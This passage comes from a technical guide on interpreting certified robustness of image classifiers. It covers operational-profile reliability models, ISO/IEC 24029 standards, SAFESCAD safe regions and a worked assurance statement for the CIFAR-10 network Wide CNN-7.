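The limit for arbitrary changes is pessimistic because it uses no information about which inputs changed. Suppose a network's certified accuracy is 70% on daytime images and 40% on night images, and night images make up 5% of the test set but 30% of use. Certified accuracy on the whole test set is 68.5%. The mix has changed by t = 25 points, so the limit for arbitrary changes is 68.5% − 25 points = 43.5%. But weighting the two figures by their shares in use gives 0.7 × 70% + 0.3 × 40% = 61%, provided the test images of each kind are typical of that kind.

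Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, develop this idea into a reliability model. They split the input space into small cells and estimate two numbers for each. One is Opᵢ, cell i's probability in the operational profile. The other is λᵢ, the share of inputs in that cell that the network misclassifies. The overall probability of an error is

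$$\lambda=\sum_i \mathrm{Op}_i\,\lambda_i.$$

For example, suppose there are three cells.

| Cell | Share of use | Local failure rate | Contribution to λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 0.1% | 0.07% |
| B | 20% | 1% | 0.20% |
| C | 10% | 20% | 2.00% |
| Total | 100% | | 2.27% |

Cell C, the rarest, contributes 88% of the failures. Halving the failure rate in cell A would lower λ by 0.035 percentage points, whereas halving it in cell C would lower λ by 1 percentage point. λ also depends heavily on how often C occurs. If C's share were 5%, with A making up the difference, λ would be about 1.3%, and if C's share were 15%, λ would be about 3.3%.

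Certified accuracy is a crude version of the same sum. Each of the n test inputs is treated as a cell with weight 1/n, and its failure rate is set to 0 if the network is correct and certified there, and to 1 otherwise. Zhao and colleagues call averaging local results over the test set "naive/over-simplified", partly because it assumes that the test set matches the inputs seen in use.

### Estimating the profile and the local failure rates

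Zhao and colleagues estimate the two numbers as follows:

1. They make the cells smaller than the distance between the closest data points with different labels, and assume that every input in a cell then has the same true label.
2. They estimate each cell's probability by kernel density estimation, which spreads a small bump of probability around each recorded input and adds up the bumps. This step doesn't need labels.
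3. They label each cell from the data points in it. If the cell is empty, they run the network on random points there and take its most common answer as the true label. If the data points in a cell have different labels, they assume that the network always fails there.
4. They run the network on random points in each cell and count the wrong answers.

A test of this used a problem posed by Siemens Mobility, a railway company, in which each input is a point in a square. With the square divided into 62,500 cells, the model estimated λ at 0.49%, but the network misclassified 1.80% of the test points. If those points are a random sample from operation, as the model assumes, their error rate is an unbiased estimate of λ, so the model's figure looks much too low.

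Two features of the method could explain the gap. It takes the network's own answers as the truth in empty cells, which hides any such cell where the network is consistently wrong. The bumps of probability were also about 50 times as wide as a cell, so they may have spread probability away from the places where most errors occur.

The published upper limits also look too low. For this problem, the paper lists a variance of 0.000004 for λ, which is a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points. By the paper's formula, the 97.5% upper limit should be about 0.88%, but the paper reports 0.49%. Either the limits are wrong or the variance column contains standard deviations.

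Images are harder because the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of pixels. Zhao and colleagues compress each image to 8 or 16 numbers, split that smaller space into cells, and test only the most probable ones. For CIFAR-10 they tested 23,000 cells at 6.74 seconds each, or about 43 hours.

One suggestion is to assume that the network always fails in the untested cells. This assumption is safe, but if the tested cells cover 99% of use, the estimate of λ cannot fall below 1%.

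In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) instead test a random sample of small regions around recorded images and weight each result by the region's estimated probability. They assume the recorded images come from operation, so common kinds of image already appear more often in the sample, and the weighting seems to count frequency twice. In the three-cell example, with cells of equal size, this second weighting would give a failure rate of about 0.54% instead of 2.27%.

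An assessor can also use proofs to bound the local failure rates. If a verifier proves that the network answers correctly throughout 60% of a cell, and inputs are spread evenly within the cell, the local failure rate is at most 40%. Both papers instead set the failure rate to the share of the cell that the proof covers. This must be a mistake, because a proof covering more of the cell would then give a higher failure rate.

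Even with these errors fixed, the result rests on assumptions that an assessor can't easily check. Dong and colleagues list seven. Two of these are that inputs are spread evenly within each cell, and that errors in the estimated probabilities and local failure rates are negligible compared with the error from sampling regions. Zhao and colleagues accept that training data often don't match the data seen in operation, because developers tend to collect similar numbers of examples from each class. They suggest estimating the profile from unlabelled operational data and updating it while the system runs.

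An operational profile also describes ordinary use, not an attack. An attacker who can choose the kind of input would send only inputs from cell C, raising the failure rate from 2.27% to 20%. If the attacker found inputs in that cell that always fail and sent only those, the rate would be 100%.

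## What standards and assurance arguments ask for

An assessor who reports on a network's robustness may have to follow a published standard. The closest match for robustness certificates is ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023), Part 2 of the international standards series *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks*. It covers formal methods, the mathematical proof techniques that include verifiers. Part 1 (2021) is an overview, and Part 3, on statistical methods, is still a draft.

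### A criterion for a whole domain

Part 2 of the ISO/IEC standard lists the three possible results of a formal method: a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result. It also states that local guarantees for a test sample "do not extend to other samples in the dataset".

Its stability criterion is more demanding, because it has to hold within a specific domain, "not just for a specific set of examples" such as a validation set. Stability is the extent to which a network's output stays the same when its input changes. A domain is a set of possible inputs, described by attributes such as the size of a face in a photograph and its angle to the camera.

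ISO/IEC's 2022 draft of Part 2 used the slightly stricter wording "not a specific set of examples". Adding "just" seems to allow examples as part of the evidence, but the criterion still applies to the whole domain.

Certified accuracy describes a set of examples, so it can't meet this criterion for the domain in which a system will operate. No useful classifier could meet it there either. ISO/IEC explains that for classification, the criterion assesses whether one particular decision holds for every input in the domain. If the domain contains both cats and trucks, a classifier would have to give them all the same answer to meet it.

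The criterion therefore makes sense only for domains where every input should get the same answer, and ISO/IEC calls it well suited to them. The ball around a test image is such a domain if the radius is small. On this reading, the CIFAR-10 classifier Wide CNN-7 meets the criterion on 6,028 such balls, and certified accuracy is a count of them.

I think this is a fair way to reconcile the two, but it means a bare "60.28%" isn't enough. ISO/IEC requires a stability criterion to define the domain, the possible outputs and the expected property. An accurate comparison between networks also needs the same task, domain and objective. Certified accuracies at 2/255 and 8/255 can't be accurately compared because their domains differ.

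Proofs over larger domains are more realistic when a network has few inputs and each one has a meaning. ISO/IEC's example is collision avoidance in air traffic. Ladner and colleagues describe several competition benchmarks of this type:

- The collision-avoidance networks have five inputs, which describe the state of the aircraft.
- In nine control tasks with two to six state variables, the verifier has to prove a safety property for every state within set limits.
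- Collins Aerospace, an aviation company, proposed a network that estimates how long a component will last. Some of its properties require the estimate to stay within an expected range whenever the inputs lie in given ranges.

Photographs are harder because a single pixel value means little by itself. ISO/IEC gives the example of proving that a car image keeps its label under every rotation of up to 5 degrees. One competition benchmark, which uses photographs of indoor objects, includes camera turns of 0.00025 degrees, 20,000 times smaller. The comparison is rough because turning a camera is different from rotating a finished image, but it gives some idea of how far current tests are from the ISO/IEC example.

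The freely available part of the 2023 standard has no rule for counting inconclusive results. How they are counted could decide whether a network passes. Suppose an organisation accepts a failure rate of up to 30%. Wide CNN-7 either misclassified or had a counterexample for 25.4% of the test images, so it passes if timeouts don't count as failures, but counting them raises the rate to 39.7% and it fails. The organisation therefore needs to choose a counting rule before anyone runs the verifier.

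### Thresholds and failure rates

The draft of Part 3 (ISO/IEC, 2025) dates from December 2025. Voting on it closed on 28 April 2026, and ISO's catalogue lists it as under development.

The draft includes a simple test for perturbations that an assessor can model explicitly. The developer specifies the perturbations that the system should withstand, and the assessor applies them to test inputs and counts the failures. If the measured failure rate is below a threshold set before the assessment, the draft requires the assessor to consider the system robust to those perturbations.

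Setting the threshold in advance stops people from choosing one they already know the network meets. The draft weakens this protection a little because, if nobody sets a threshold when the project starts, the developer has to set one during design, taking into account a baseline performance evaluation. An assessor should check that this baseline didn't use the final test data.

The ISO/IEC draft doesn't suggest a value for the threshold, which depends on the task, the use and current good practice. It also doesn't require a minimum sample size or a confidence interval. Confidence intervals appear only in an example about retraining a network on many resampled versions of its data, where they measure variation between trained networks rather than uncertainty in the failure rate of one finished network.

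Suppose a network passes a test if it fails on fewer than 5% of the inputs. A network that fails on 4 of 100 inputs passes, and so does one that fails on 400 of 10,000. The 95% confidence interval is 1.1–9.9% for the first and 3.6–4.4% for the second, so only the second result is good evidence that the true failure rate is below 5%. A network with a true failure rate of 6% would pass the test with 100 inputs about 28% of the time.

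An assessor can account for sampling error by comparing the threshold with the upper confidence limit on the failure rate instead of the measured rate. A network with no failures would then need at least 59 test inputs to meet a 5% threshold with 95% confidence. ISO/IEC TR 24029-1 (2021) is closer to this approach because it describes using "an appropriate statistical test" to decide whether a network is robust enough.

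Small samples become a bigger problem if the assessor splits the domain into regions. ISO/IEC allows this with a justification and requires each region to meet its own threshold. If 1,000 test inputs cover 20 regions equally, each region has only 50. Even if a region has no failures, the assessor can only rule out failure rates above about 5.8% for that region.

The assessor also needs to know what counts as a failure, which in a stability test is any change in the output. In one of the draft's examples, the test swaps neighbouring characters in a text and checks whether the answer changes. As with certificates, a constant classifier would pass every such test, so a stability result should be reported with an accuracy figure.

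For adversarial robustness, the draft instead measures how often an attack within a fixed perturbation size causes a misclassification. Subtracting that rate from 100% gives the accuracy after attack.

### What statistical testing adds to proofs

Formal methods can give guarantees, whereas ISO/IEC describes statistical estimates of failure probability as "not sound". It adds that statistical methods can explore the entire input space and provide counterexamples. "Explore" can only mean that the samples may come from anywhere in the space, because no test could run every possible photograph. Sampling can easily miss a rare perturbation that an attacker would find, as in the earlier examples of random noise.

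Statistical testing is more useful for checking the premises that connect a test set to a system in use. The draft requires test data that represent the domain of use and cover as much of it as possible. Test inputs should also be independent of the training data in meaning, as far as is practical. This would exclude, for example, another photograph of the same car from almost the same angle.

Once the system is running, someone has to keep collecting representative data and testing the network against the same thresholds, more often if the risk is high. This can show that the inputs have changed, which a certificate from before deployment can't do. Stability tests are convenient for this because they compare the network's outputs before and after a perturbation, so the new inputs don't need labels.

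The draft also recommends statistical tests when developers adapt a network to new hardware, which may change its numerical precision or the order of its calculations. These tests can show whether the failure rate still meets the threshold, but they don't make the old proofs valid for the new arithmetic. Murray's tampered digit classifier, for instance, kept almost all its accuracy even though its certificates were false.

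### Safe regions in a driving project

The University of York hosts guidance from SAFESCAD, a project on cars that share control with a human driver. In *2.3.3 Verification of the learned model*, Grese and Pasareanu explain how to verify a network for such a car, using the example of a classifier that predicts whether a driver's reaction will be slow, medium or fast.

They use a verifier called Marabou for three kinds of check around individual inputs:

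- Local robustness, with the radius written as δ.
- Targeted robustness: no input within δ gets one particular wrong answer. In their example, a fast reaction is never labelled slow.
- Sensitivity: the answer stays the same when only one input value changes. The limit can be different for increases and decreases.

Targeted robustness is easier to prove than local robustness because it rules out only one error, but the assessor has to choose the right one. If the car is about to hand control to the driver, mistaking a slow reaction for a fast one is presumably worse than the error in the example.

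Grese and Pasareanu note that these guarantees cover only small regions around individual points. To cover more of the input space, they suggest a method called DeepSafe:

1. Group the data into clusters in which all the points have the same label.
2. Run the verifier around the centre of each cluster to find a radius within which the network's answer doesn't change.
3. Keep the resulting balls as "safe regions".

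They expect these regions to be larger than those around individual inputs, and describe them as parts of the input space where "the network behaves as expected". They suggest that a deployed system could use the regions as run-time guards, or a safety controller could use them to judge how far to trust a prediction.

The proof shows only that the network gives the same answer throughout a region. People have checked the correct answer only at the data points, so the claim that the network is right elsewhere in the region depends on the clustering. This may be a reasonable assumption, but the word "safe" suggests that it has been proved.

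The guidance does not give the radii, the number of regions or the share of inputs that fall inside them. An assessor would need these figures to argue for a guard. Suppose 600 of 1,000 new labelled inputs from operation fall inside the regions, and the network gets all 600 right. The guard would then accept about 60% of inputs, and the error rate among accepted inputs would be below 0.5% with 95% confidence. The test inputs would have to be separate from the data used to form the clusters.

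### An argument with each premise marked

An assurance argument explains in writing why the evidence supports a claim about a system. ISO/IEC explains in Part 1 that current methods give only "several partial indicators", which an assessor has to combine. By marking each premise as proved, estimated or assumed, the assessor can show how much of the final claim the proofs support.

An example is the claim that Wide CNN-7 will classify at least 58.7% of inputs correctly in use, even if an attacker changes every pixel value by up to 2/255. The 58.7% is the lower confidence limit given earlier, with an allowance for up to 1% false proofs.

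| Premise | Status | If the premise is false |
|---|---|---|
| For 6,028 test images, every input within 2/255 gets the image's label. | Proved, apart from any false proofs | The count of certified images is too high. |
| At most 1% of these proofs are false for the network as it runs. | Assumed, with some support from tests of the verifier | Each further 1% of false proofs lowers the limit by about 0.6 points. |
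| The test labels are correct. | Assumed, unless people recheck a random sample | Some certified answers may be wrong. |
| The test images are independent random draws from the population, and nobody used them to choose the network. | Assumed, with support from development records if these exist | The confidence interval no longer applies. |
| Robust accuracy in the population is at least 58.7%. | Estimated from the rows above | The sample was unusually favourable, which has at most a 2.5% chance. |
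| Before any perturbation, inputs in use have the same distribution as the population. | Assumed, or estimated from data collected in use | Accuracy may be lower by up to the share of inputs that differ. |
| No perturbation in use changes a pixel value by more than 2/255. | Assumed, or estimated from measurements | Accuracy may be lower by up to the share of inputs that move further. |
| The correct answer doesn't change within that radius. | Assumed | A certified answer may be wrong after the perturbation. |

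Only the first premise is proved, and that proof depends on the verifier. Running the verifier longer might certify more images, but it wouldn't support any of the assumptions about use.

An assessor can replace some of those assumptions with estimates by taking measurements. For example, if the assessor compares 1,000 randomly chosen inputs from deployment with clean reference images and finds that none differs by more than 2/255, then with 95% confidence fewer than 0.3% of inputs differ by more than that. This lowers the guaranteed accuracy from 58.7% to 58.4%.

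This adds another way for the claim to be wrong. The chance of error is at most 2.5% for the accuracy limit and 5% for the new one, so the assessor can claim 58.4% with at least 92.5% confidence. Measurements of ordinary use are also of little use for predicting what an attacker will do, because an attacker can choose to make larger changes. If attacks are a concern, something in the system has to prevent those changes.

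The argument covers only the classifier. A claim that the whole system is safe needs a separate analysis of what happens when the classifier is wrong, since the guarantee allows wrong answers on up to 41.3% of inputs.

### A complete statement for one network

The statement below uses the published results for Wide CNN-7. An assessor writing one for a real system should add the verifier's version and settings, the hardware and the arithmetic that the deployed network uses.

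> Wide CNN-7 classifies CIFAR-10 photographs. The property under test is that every input within an ℓ∞ distance of 2/255 from a test image gets that image's true label, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. The verifier α,β-CROWN tried to prove this for all 10,000 test images, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. It proved the property for 6,028 images, refuted it for 1,076 and ran out of time on 1,433. The network misclassified the other 1,463. If the proofs are correct, robust accuracy on the test images is between 60.28% and 74.61%. If the test images are independent random draws from a population of labelled photographs and nobody used them to choose the network, robust accuracy in that population is between 59.3% and 75.5%, with 95% confidence. Allowing for up to 1% false proofs, which is an assumption about the verifier and not a measurement on this network, reduces the lower limit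 to 58.7%. The lower limit applies to accuracy in use only if inputs come from the same population, no perturbation changes a pixel value by more than 2/255, and the correct label stays the same within that distance. It doesn't cover other changes, such as rotation, blur or a different camera.

The count of 1,076 refuted images is calculated from the ordinary accuracy, certified accuracy and number of timeouts that Ladner and colleagues report. It is the 8,537 correctly classified images minus the proofs and timeouts. This assumes, as before, that the unresolved points were all timeouts on correctly classified images. If some timeouts fell on misclassified images, the verifier refuted more than 1,076 of the correctly classified ones.

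The assessor also needs to check the condition about choosing the network, because CIFAR-10 is a public test set and the developers may have used it to make that choice. The assessor should either find out how they used it or treat the confidence interval as optimistic.

A shorter summary could easily overstate these results. Here are three examples, with corrections.

| Overstatement | What is wrong with it | Corrected version |
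|---|---|---|
| "The network is provably robust on 60% of inputs." | The proofs cover 6,028 test images. The share for new inputs is an estimate. | "The verifier proved robustness at 2/255 for 60.28% of the test images. We estimate that robust accuracy in the population is at least 58.7%, allowing for 1% false proofs." |
| "The network withstands small changes on 75% of the test images." | This counts all 1,433 timeouts as successes. | "The verifier proved robustness for 60.28% of the test images and reached no verdict on another 14.33%." |
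| "The deployed system will be right at least 60% of the time, even under attack." | This ignores sampling error and possible false proofs, and leaves out the conditions on inputs and attacks. | "If inputs match the test population and attacks stay within 2/255 without changing the correct label, we estimate that the classifier will be right at least 58.7% of the time." |

The corrected versions still depend on the full statement for the confidence level and the other assumptions, so the assessor should publish the full statement with them.
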